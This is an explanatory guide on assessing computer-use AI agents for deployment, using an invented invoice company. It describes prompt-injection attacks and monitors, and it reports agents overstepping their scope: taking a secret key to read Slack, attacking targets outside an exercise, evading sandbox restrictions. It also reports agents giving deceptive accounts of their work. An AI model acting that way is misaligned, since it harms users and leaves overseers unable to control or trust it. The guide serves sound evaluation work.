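# How to judge whether an experimental computer-use agent is ready to deploy

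## What computer-use agents are and what a preview label means

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Most automation instead passes data between programs through an interface built for the purpose. Plenty of office software has no such interface, so a person has to operate it by hand, and a computer-use agent can take over some of that work. Google, one of the companies that offer these agents, suggests using them for repetitive data entry, testing web applications, and gathering prices and reviews.

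The companies that build these agents (the developers) have tended to release them before calling them finished, under labels such as "beta" or "preview", with sample code and a security warning. At a company or public body that wants to use one (the deploying organisation), whoever approves or refuses the deployment has to know what the agent does and how far to rely on the label.

### The agent loop

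The model runs on the developer's side and does not control the computer directly. It receives text and pictures and sends back requests. A separate program, which the deploying organisation runs, carries out the requests on the computer and reports the results to the model. This repeated exchange is called the agent loop.

Suppose a company wants an agent to enter supplier invoices into its accounting software. An employee tells it to enter the invoice open on the screen. The company's program sends the model this instruction, a description of the actions it can request, and a screenshot. The model replies with a request to left-click at the position of the "New invoice" button in the screenshot. Nothing changes on the screen until the program checks that the click is allowed and performs it. The program then takes a new screenshot, which shows an empty form, and sends it to the model. The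 model requests a click on the "Supplier" field, and the cycle repeats.

Google and Anthropic document almost the same loop. In the version that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, taking a screenshot is one of 17 actions the model can request, along with clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on small text.

Where a click lands depends on both the model and the program that carries it out. Google's model gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, and the program has to convert them to pixels. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a request for the point (450, 120) means the pixel 648 across (450/1000 × 1440) and 108 down (120/1000 × 900). A program that skipped the conversion would click almost 200 pixels too far to the left. Anthropic's model gives positions in the pixels of the screenshot it received, so a program that shrinks its screenshots has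 to scale the positions back up. Anthropic says that when clicks consistently miss in one direction, the likely cause is missing scaling, which is a fault in the program rather than the model.

The loop stops when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds (ten by default in Anthropic's simplified example). A finished run therefore does not prove that the task succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that its model, Claude, sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking the result. The model can also miss what happens between screenshots. *Developing a computer use model*, in which Anthropic introduced the technique, compared the model's view of the screen to a flipbook and acknowledged that the model could miss short-lived notifications. For example, an error message that appeared for a second after someone pressed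 "Save" might never reach the model.

Anthropic's newest version lets the model request several actions in one reply. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because a later action usually depends on an earlier one. This saves time, but it changes when a person has to check the work. One reply could contain a click on the amount field, the amount itself, a click on "Save" and a request for a screenshot. If the company's program paused for a clerk only between replies, the clerk would see the invoice after it had been saved. If customers want a person to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic tells them to put the check before each action runs.

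The developer supplies the model, the definitions of the actions and some safety checks. It usually adds a reference implementation, which is sample code for a working agent loop, often inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach and damage). The deploying organisation is responsible for everything else, including the machine, the applications and accounts on it, the program that clicks, the logs, and the rule about when a person must approve. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) summed up the arrangement as "You provide the computer" in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, written on the day Anthropic announced it. Customers can now rent the machine as well, but they must still decide which accounts and data the agent gets. Google made hosted sandboxes for computer use generally available on 9 September 2026, according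 to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

The program also sends its screenshots to the developer. Anthropic says it processes them as part of each request, while the session's files stay in the customer's environment. The screenshots show whatever is on the screen at the time, including anything unrelated to the invoice.

### Prompt injection

Both developers warn specifically about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an image, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user.

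OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a harmless example. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) A user asked Operator, OpenAI's agent, to go to Gmail and check email. The inbox contained a message whose subject line presented it as instructions for the agent, and the text told the agent to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether it should proceed, so OpenAI counts the case as a success for its safeguards. But in its question, Operator said the user had requested the survey, which was false. Asking first prevented the mistake, even though Operator had not worked out whose instruction it was reading.

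A computer-use agent is exposed to prompt injection because it has to read the screen to do its job. It reads button labels, form fields and error messages to know where to click, and a planted sentence reaches it in the same picture. The model receives both the user's instruction and the stranger's sentence as input, and has to judge which one carries authority. Anyone who can put text on the screen can try to influence that judgement, and for the invented company that includes every supplier who sends an invoice. The consequences can go beyond a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent can click and may be logged in. OpenAI made a related point when it opened its model to outside programmers, saying that a successful injection can do more outside the browser, on a user's own operating system.

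Developers have built defences against planted instructions. Anthropic trains its model to resist them and automatically scans content from the screen for suspicious text, unless a customer asks it not to. Google also offers a scan of screenshots, but the customer has to switch it on.

### Releases from 2024 to 2026

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic launched the first of these releases, a public beta built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It called the agent slow and often error-prone, but released it anyway because it preferred to face the safety problems while its models were still too weak to need stricter safeguards.

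OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for a limited group of users. Operator carried out everyday tasks in a browser, such as ordering groceries. In March 2025, OpenAI let selected programmers build on the underlying model, which it called computer-use-preview.

Google released a specialised computer-use model in public preview on 7 October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) says the model worked best in web browsers and was not yet suited to controlling a whole desktop. On 24 June 2026, Google built the capability into a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and extended it to mobile and desktop environments. Quiros (2026) announced that release for Google in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* without using the word "preview". But Google's technical release notes for the same day, which survive in a third-party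 copy, Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), call it "public preview support".

On 19 August 2026, Anthropic took computer use out of beta on its own API (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Until then, each request had to include a beta header, a line that switches on an unfinished feature. The new version does not need one. Google has meanwhile kept adding models, and Google Cloud now lists computer use as a function of Gemini 4 Neon.

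### What the labels commit a developer to

A preview label doesn't mean much, and its meaning varies by company. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) defines a research preview as an early look at something that may well change significantly, and a beta as further along and stable enough for regular use. Under either label, performance may vary and Anthropic may remove the feature. Anthropic's *Beta headers* describes the features accessed through those headers simply as experimental. A 2025 version stated more bluntly that such features could change without notice in ways that break a customer's program.

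OpenAI's *Service Terms* treat alpha, preview, early access and beta offerings alike, as "Beta Services". Customers get them "as-is", for testing and evaluation, and OpenAI excludes them from indemnification, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain legal claims. For an approver, these terms may be the most concrete consequence of the word "preview", and they apply however well the agent works.

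Google says in its guide to model names that customers may use preview models in production, but it recommends a stable model, which usually does not change, for most production applications. Google's own teams had already put the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model into production for software testing by the day its public preview began.

These definitions deal with change, withdrawal and liability. They don't cover error rates or attack success rates (the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants). They are still useful, because a preview agent may change as soon as next month, and its earlier test results may then no longer apply. This problem can continue after the agent leaves beta. Anthropic kept the older beta versions running after August 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not work with them on Anthropic's own interface when it launched on 22 September.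 Customers who had built on the beta had to rewrite their programs before they could use the newer model there.

### Labels and risk

Anthropic has removed the beta label from its computer-use tool but kept the warnings, so the label's absence doesn't show that the risk has fallen. In November 2026 its documentation said that the tool needs no beta header, but also that Claude in some circumstances follows commands in content even against the user's instructions. Willison quoted nearly the same sentence on the first day of the public beta, two years earlier. Anthropic still tells customers to isolate the agent from sensitive data and actions, even with its scanning in place.

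Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announced that computer use had become generally available and described what had changed. The agent could now take several actions per turn, and customers with a suitable contract could use it for work that falls under HIPAA, the American law on health data. One customer reported that its longest insurance-claims process had dropped from 32 minutes to 13. These are real improvements, but the announcement gives no figure for the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

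On 7 September 2026, Google's documentation still described computer use as a preview capability that may contain errors and security vulnerabilities. But not every model that supported it was labelled a preview. Google described one of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, as its "previous stable model". Anthropic applies its beta label to the version of the tool, so a customer can run Claude Opus 5.5 with the older beta tool through Amazon's Bedrock service, or with the version that has left beta through Anthropic's own interface. Since the model is the same in both cases, the beta label alone is a poor reason to conclude that one is safe and the other is not.

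A preview label can also be a real warning about risk, and an approver should treat it as one. OpenAI said it chose the name computer-use-preview because of the risks, including mistakes outside the browser and a larger attack surface for prompt injection. But the removal of a label does not show that the risks are gone. A developer may drop it because the interface has become stable, while the agent still follows instructions in a stranger's email.

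This is why approval involves two decisions. The developer decides whether the model and its safeguards are fit to release to customers whose tasks it mostly cannot foresee. The deploying organisation makes the narrower decision of whether a specific agent, with specific accounts and data, may do a specific job. Google DeepMind urged everyone building on its 2025 preview to test their systems thoroughly before launch. It could hardly have done that testing for them, because it had no way of knowing, for example, how the invented company's accounting software responds when someone presses "Save" twice.

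## How developers decide that an agent may be released

OpenAI and Google publish part of their reasoning about a release in system cards, which Google calls model cards. The cards cover severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and ordinary harm, such as sending an email to the wrong person. For severe harm, OpenAI has published levels that bear on whether it may release a model at all. For ordinary harm, both companies mostly describe their tests and safeguards without saying what result would have stopped the release. An approver at the invented invoice company mostly has to worry about ordinary harm.

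### Operator's release in January 2025

OpenAI began by listing the tasks people might give Operator and the actions it would take to complete them. OpenAI then sorted both by how much harm could follow and how easily someone could undo it. Buying the wrong pair of shoes would annoy the user, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and blocked it.

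OpenAI then divided the risks into three categories by who was at fault. In a harmful task, the user asks for something wrong, such as an order for a regulated chemical. In a model mistake, the request is reasonable but the agent gets it wrong. In a prompt injection, a website or email misleads the agent. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful tasks and to ask for confirmation before actions that were hard to undo. It also added a separate monitor that paused the agent when the screen seemed to contain planted instructions.

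OpenAI's own staff tested the agent without these safeguards. Outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from 20 countries then tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI told them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some built mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might miss the worst real-world cases, and said this was why it started with a limited group of users it could watch closely. It planned to widen access slowly as it learned.

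The formal rule for releasing Operator came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. At the time, the framework scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Operator scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else.

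OpenAI reused the persuasion and cybersecurity scores of GPT-4o, the model Operator was built on. It ran new tests in the two areas where using a mouse and keyboard might change the result, and Operator scored low there in large part because it was clumsy. In one biological test, it found the right page of a gene database in all ten attempts but never correctly reported the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus sequence. It also misread Bitcoin addresses and passwords for software services, because it read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting. These errors were reassuring about biological weapons, but they would have been a problem for the invented company, because a supplier's bank account number is also a long, random-looking string.

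The rule didn't cover ordinary mistakes, though OpenAI did measure them. On 100 typical requests, without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, but it gave no maximum error rate for release. It also gave no maximum for prompt injection, and it released Operator while the model still fell for 23% of the attacks in a small test set, relying on the other safeguards to catch them.

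### A new model under the same name

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. Its addendum (OpenAI, 2025) shows which evidence the company thought it had to renew.

OpenAI reran the tests for disallowed content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), harmful tasks, confirmations and prompt injection. The new model did slightly better on confirmations and injections, and wrongly refused 13% of harmless tasks in one test, down from 30%. OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data. It carried over o3's ratings for severe risks after checking that the new Operator did worse than o3 itself on biological tests. It left the injection monitor unchanged and gave no new figure for it. It also gave no new count of errors on everyday requests, although a different model might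 well make different errors.

The addendum covered the version of Operator that ordinary users had. Outside programmers who built their own agents through OpenAI's API, which lets their programs call the model, still got the version based on GPT-4o. Any of them who used the newest published results to approve an agent would have been relying on tests of a different model.

### Google's evaluations

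Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists four kinds of safety evaluation and is more specific about who carries out some of them than others.

| Evaluation | Who carries it out | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training and development evaluations | Automated tests and human evaluators; Google names no team | To follow the model's progress during and after training |
| Human red teaming | Specialist teams | To look for weaknesses and breaches of safety policy |
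| Assurance evaluations | Human evaluators independent of the model's development team | To assess decisions about responsibility and safety |
| Ethics and safety reviews | Google names no reviewers | To review the model before release |

"Independent" in this table means independent of the people who developed the model. Google doesn't say that any of these evaluators came from outside the company. Google also relied on the ethics and safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model it adapted for computer use. The card describes specific dangers of computer use, such as clicking the wrong button or filling in the wrong form, but it gives no rate for any of them.

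Google did not assess the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Google reasoned that customers could use the model only to control browsers and mobile apps, so its capabilities were too limited to fall within the framework's scope. OpenAI had applied its own framework to a browser agent less than nine months earlier. A released agent may therefore have passed a test for severe risk, or its developer may have decided that no such test was necessary.

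Google reported success rates on ordinary tasks, including some that an outside company measured. On WebVoyager, a test of tasks on websites, Google's model scored 88.9% on the official leaderboard and OpenAI's agent scored 87.0%. When Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, ran the test, Google's model scored 79.9% and OpenAI's 61.0%. Google warned that such results are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. The two sets of scores differ enough that an approver should find out who ran a test before relying on the score.

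### How OpenAI released a model rated "Critical"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating now means something different than it did under the rule for Operator, which would seem to forbid this release. Operator's score described the risk that remained after safeguards, while Astra's describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

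Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Over the following weeks, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In one test, Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. Experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12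 hours. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

The safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with harmful actions the model might take without being asked. Against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added automated checks, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the normal settings that ordinary customers get, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

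OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions, and added a monitor as an extra layer of protection. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary but withheld details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders cannot check what OpenAI counted as sufficient.

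The card also reports a test that is closer to office work. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, at a rate of 3.4%, against 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, reduced Astra's rate to 3.0%. The policy helped most with unauthorised transactions, where the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%.

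OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often Astra would go wrong in normal use. They do show a large improvement on the previous model. But OpenAI again stated no maximum rate that Astra had to stay under.

OpenAI's levels apply only to its own models. An approver considering an agent from Anthropic or Google needs that company's current framework and latest card, because developers do not share definitions of terms like "Critical".

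### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, where it would handle more complex work with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests.

The tests found problems with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, meaning whether an agent stays within what the user has allowed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes cases where the model continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi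 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it told users about its work.

The same model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI calls giving up too early "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remained difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

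The invented company would face this problem when an invoice arrived from a supplier that wasn't in its accounting software. A cautious agent would stop and tell a clerk. A persistent one might create a new supplier record, or look for an account with permission to create one, and then report only that it had entered the invoice. The company would much prefer the cautious agent, even though it would complete fewer invoices. Inaccurate reports would make the problem worse, because the clerk would be relying on them to check the agent's work.

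No published figure shows how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6 Astra also exceeded its authority at times and OpenAI still released it, so the company must allow some failures of this kind, though nobody outside it can tell how many. Before the release, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Its monitor flagged 34 cases as serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

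This decision shows that OpenAI was willing to cancel a launch because of how a model behaved, even though the news came out the day before its developer conference. It also shows that a newer version can be better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its limits. A customer who had approved GPT-6 Astra would have had no good reason to approve GPT-6.1 based on the earlier tests.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Mint notes that a different model was involved in a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around the internet restrictions on its training environment.

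### What a deploying organisation can infer from a release

A release is some evidence that the developer looked for severe risks and believed it had them under control. It is weaker evidence that the agent is ready for a particular office job, partly because the customer may not be running the same system the developer tested.

OpenAI does not apply Astra's monitor to one of its programming interfaces, the Chat Completions API. Customers can also use the Responses API in a way that makes the monitor check each request separately, so it cannot connect the requests or pause the task automatically. OpenAI says that even with full coverage, the monitor may miss bad behaviour or act only after the harm has happened. If the invented company builds its own program, its choice of interface determines whether it gets a safeguard that was part of OpenAI's case for release.

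OpenAI supplies its confirmation policy to users by default, as part of the agent's instructions. A company that writes its own instructions should check that they still include an equivalent policy. It should also plan for interruptions, because OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that appear unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops, which could leave a batch of 200 invoices with the 73rd half entered.

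Outside organisations checked parts of the evidence for Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 prompt injections, some of them aimed at computer use. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections. The 8.5% and 99.79% figures are compatible because they come from different attacks and OpenAI averaged over single attempts. An approver who saw only OpenAI's figure would probably be more confident in Astra's safety than one who saw both.

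The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, which may have affected the results. Still, the difference is a strong reason to tell an agent plainly what it may not access.

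AISI's work also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planted tempting targets around a cybersecurity exercise, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. But AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out the simulated software attacks, according to Mint. The two tests rank the models' safety differently, and neither resembles a task like entering invoices.

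Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest effort setting, the model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. None of these organisations had a vote on the release. OpenAI had stated in Operator's card that taking part in its testing did not mean endorsing its deployment plans.

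OpenAI also earns money from a release and falls behind competitors if it waits. On the day Astra launched, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and Perplexity had released such agents before OpenAI's new model. The shelved release shows that commercial interest does not always decide the outcome. But even a scrupulous developer weighs the total benefit to its customers against the total harm, so it might reasonably accept an error rate far too high for one company that pays suppliers from a single bank account.

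### Who bears the risk of an early release

Developers argue that they have to release agents to learn how they fail. OpenAI said of Operator that real-world situations were too complex to model fully in advance, and that it expected new kinds of errors and attacks after release. This seems right, since OpenAI's red teamers had to avoid causing real harm and were therefore bound to miss some failures. Developers can also fix a problem quickly once they know about it. After discoveries in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. A small first release lets a developer find such problems while few people are exposed to them. Google DeepMind likewise gave outside users early access before it opened its model to the public.

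Anthropic argued in 2024 that agents should be released while they are still weak. That argument is much less convincing for a model that can break into a hardened browser. OpenAI did not rely on it for Astra's cyber capabilities and restricted them from the start.

The objection to early release is that the first users bear the losses from mistakes that the developer learns from. OpenAI's terms make this worse because they exclude preview releases from indemnification. Early release also puts people at risk who never agreed to it. For example, an agent can send a confidential email containing someone else's details to the wrong address. Confirmations reduce the danger, but they leave the user to do unpaid safety checks, such as noticing the wrong recipient before clicking "Yes".

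I find the developers' argument persuasive as a reason to release to a few people before many.

An early release to a few users does not give any particular company a reason to be one of them. Early use makes most sense where someone is watching closely enough to notice a mistake and can easily undo it. The invented company could meet both conditions by starting with copies of last year's invoices in a test account. If it started with live payments, OpenAI would learn little more, and the company could lose money.

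## Defining the job and setting the pass marks before testing

The same agent can be ready for one office job and unfit for another. Microsoft reports that the computer-use tool in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, succeeds at about 80% of web-based tasks but only about 35% of tasks in desktop applications. It doesn't say which tasks or which model it measured. The figures are also undated, so they may predate the general release on 13 May 2026 that Lazrek (2026) announced in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*. Newer models may do better, but a company that tried the agent only on websites could still find that it fails much more often in a desktop accounting program.

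Permissions matter as much as the task. An agent that misreads an amount is a nuisance if its account can only save drafts, but dangerous if the account can pay suppliers. So an approver has to judge the agent doing a defined job with defined permissions. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS's guide to one of its models, recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use.

### The job specification

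Before anyone tests the agent, the approver should have a written description of the job. AWS gives a short example in which Nova Act, its browser agent, submits employees' applications for health benefits. AWS lists the steps, the inputs and outputs, how the inputs can vary, and the impact of errors. It rates an incorrect submission as high impact and a delay as medium. The agent passes applications with missing data to the human resources department.

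The invented company receives 200 supplier invoices a week as PDF files. Clerks type them into an accounting program that has no programming interface, and the company wants an agent to do the copying. The agent may only create drafts. A finance manager approves them in batches and makes the payments from her own account. Microsoft promotes its agent to finance departments for much the same job, copying data from invoices into accounting systems.

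"Enter supplier invoices" is too vague to test. The company should look through several months of past invoices and list the kinds it finds, such as poor scans, credit notes, foreign currencies, suppliers missing from the program, and invoices sent twice. The specification then gives the right outcome for each kind. For example, an invoice from a new supplier should go to a clerk, and a duplicate should produce no new draft. The company can exclude some kinds of invoice from the job, but the test should still include them, because the agent has to recognise them and leave them alone.

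The job definition also covers the accounts and data the agent can reach. By default, Microsoft's tool runs with the credentials of the person who set it up. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* warns that anyone who uses a shared agent with this setting can act with that person's access on the machine. If the finance manager set up the invoice agent this way, it could gain her right to make payments, so the agent needs its own account.

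The agent also needs a way to log in. Anthropic tells customers to put the username and password in the model's instructions, but warns that working in applications that require a login increases the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of page text and screenshots. The invented company could open the program and log in before each run, so that the model never receives the password.

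The specification should describe permitted actions by their effect. One of Microsoft's sample tasks is to copy an invoice into a web form and submit it, "no confirmation needed". This is harmless on Microsoft's demonstration site, but in a real accounting program a "Submit" button might save a draft or record a debt the company owes. The invented company permits its agent to read an invoice, look up an existing supplier, fill in the form and save a draft. The agent may not create suppliers, change their bank details, approve drafts, make payments or send messages.

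The company then has to work out which errors it can undo. A clerk can correct a wrong amount in a draft, but once the manager has approved the draft and paid the invoice, the company has to ask the supplier for its money back. If the agent skips an invoice without telling anyone, the supplier gets paid late. A changed bank account number could send several payments to a stranger before anyone noticed. The company also can't take back leaked data, which may include a self-employed supplier's home address.

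The last item is whether the company needs a computer-use agent at all. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's desktop product Cowork first tries a connector, which is a direct link to another service, then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither will work. Anthropic says that fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while doing so on the screen takes much longer and is more error-prone.

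A programming interface would usually be safer for invoices too. The company's software would send the amount to a named field, so nothing could click the wrong button, and the company could check the value before sending it. A model that read the invoices could still misread a number or obey a planted instruction, but it would have fewer ways to do damage. The main argument for using an agent is that the accounting program in this invented example has no such interface. If the vendor adds one, the company should reconsider using the agent.

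### Uses the developers advise against

The developers give broad advice about which jobs to avoid, and it differs between companies and even between one company's products.

| Advice from | Uses to avoid | Exception for human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to customers who build their own agents | Tasks that need perfect precision or sensitive user information | Yes, the advice applies to use without human oversight |
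| Anthropic, to users of Cowork | Financial accounts and investments, legal documents, health information, and apps containing other people's personal information | None stated |
| Google | Critical decisions, sensitive data, and actions where serious errors cannot be corrected | None stated, though Google recommends close supervision for important tasks |
| Microsoft | Financial transactions, and recommendations or scoring in areas such as hiring, healthcare and finance | None stated |

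Anthropic is stricter with Cowork's users, probably because Cowork works directly on their computers, with no sandbox between the model and the applications. Anthropic also says that computer use in Cowork lacks the permission checks that its other tools have. By contrast, a customer who builds an agent can put it on a separate machine with a restricted account.

The invoice job is designed to avoid some of these exclusions. The finance manager still decides whether to pay, so the agent makes no critical decision, and a clerk can correct or delete a draft. It is less clear whether the job requires too much precision. Every digit of an invoice matters, but the company can accept a few wrong drafts if they are unlikely to lead to serious losses.

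Sensitive data is harder to avoid. Google's warning does not define "sensitive", but a sample safety instruction in Google's *Computer Use model and tool* treats financial records and bank account numbers as sensitive. The company could cover the bank details on the agent's copies of the invoices, but the accounting program would still be full of financial records. On a plain reading, the job goes against Google's advice, even though Google also suggests using its agents for repetitive data entry.

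Under Anthropic's advice to customers who build agents, the job is acceptable with human oversight, but Anthropic doesn't say how much is enough. It also tells customers to always review and verify the agent's actions and logs carefully, which could mean checking every invoice. The invented company plans to check a quarter of the invoices and rely on restricted permissions for the rest. That is a defensible reading of the advice but not the strictest, so the approver should record who accepted it and why.

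Google's sample instruction also creates a practical problem, because it tells the agent to stop for permission before transferring user data between systems, which is the entire invoice job. Customers can write their own version and switch off some of Google's built-in policies. But Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation, and its terms forbid customers from bypassing these requests. If the agent stopped at every invoice, clerks would have to attend to all 200.

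### Limits on speed, clicking and spreadsheets

Anthropic says its agent may be too slow compared with a person, and recommends using it for work where speed isn't critical. The agent is therefore much better suited to processing invoices, which can wait overnight, than to helping a clerk who has a supplier on the phone.

Clicking is a bigger concern. Anthropic says the model may get screen positions wrong or invent them, and that dropdown menus and scrollbars can be tricky. It suggests using keyboard shortcuts instead. Microsoft also lists date pickers and custom controls as difficult, and says its agent can get stuck in a loop when it encounters an unexpected screen. An invoice form may well have a dropdown menu for the supplier and a date picker for the due date, so the company should test both fields closely.

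Spreadsheets are also hard for agents to use. Anthropic recommends fine-grained mouse control for selecting individual cells and says complex operations may take several attempts. It also warns that reliability may be lower in niche applications or when the agent uses several applications at once. To compare each invoice with a spreadsheet of orders, the invented company's agent would have to use a spreadsheet and an obscure accounting program at the same time. The company leaves that comparison to its clerks, which makes the agent's job smaller but gives it a better chance of doing the job well.

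The specification should also define the starting point. Google warns that pop-ups, notifications and layout changes can confuse its model, and recommends starting each task from a known, clean state. For this job, that could be one invoice open beside an empty form.

These warnings include no numbers apart from Microsoft's two success rates. The company can use the warnings to choose which cases to test, but not to predict how often the agent will get an invoice wrong.

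### The pass marks

A pass mark is a result, fixed before testing, that the agent must reach to be deployed. The invented company sets the following:

- At least 95% of invoices are correct after any human review, shown at 95% confidence.
- Clerks have to review at most 25% of invoices.
- The agent has no technical ability to make a payment.

The company writes down the pass marks before testing because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. After two months of work on a trial, a score of 91% can look close enough, and someone will say that the failed invoices were unusual. The company can't take its pass marks from the developers, since OpenAI and Google published no maximum rate of ordinary errors for their own releases.

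Each mark needs a definition. An invoice is correct only if every field in the draft matches it exactly. Creating a draft when there should be none is an error. An invoice counts as reviewed whenever a clerk has to deal with it, either because the agent asked for help or because the company's oversight policy (the rule for which of the agent's actions or results a person must check) required it. The finance manager's approval does not count as review, because she approves a list of suppliers and totals without comparing each draft with its invoice.

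The first mark allows ten wrong drafts a week out of 200 invoices. The company accepts that number because most of the mistakes would be easy to fix, though the manager might miss some and pay the wrong amount. A company with a few very large invoices might reasonably set a higher mark. A test score of exactly 95% would not meet the confidence requirement, because the agent might have been lucky with the sample.

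The limit on review stops the company from reaching 95% by having clerks redo everything, and it also affects how accurate the agent must be. Suppose the clerks check 50 invoices a week and correct every mistake they find. If they choose the 50 at random, they will find about a quarter of the mistakes. The agent can then make about 13 mistakes a week, so it must get roughly 93% of invoices right on its own. If all 50 happened to be wrong, the agent could make 60 mistakes and still pass, because the clerks would fix 50 of them, so it would need to get only 70% right. Real review will fall somewhere between these extremes, and clerks will miss some mistakes, so it is worth testing whether the agent asks for help with the right invoices.

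### What permissions must enforce

The ban on payments needs different evidence. A thousand test runs without a payment would show that payments were rare, but not that they were impossible. Instructing the agent not to pay wouldn't make them impossible either, because the model might not follow the instruction.

An agent's requests for human help aren't a reliable safeguard either. Microsoft's agent can pause to ask a human reviewer a question, but Microsoft warns that these requests depend on the model's probabilistic behaviour and may not appear when a person would want them. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe or to enforce rules. Anthropic likewise says that its model's trained caution doesn't replace blocking access to sensitive apps.

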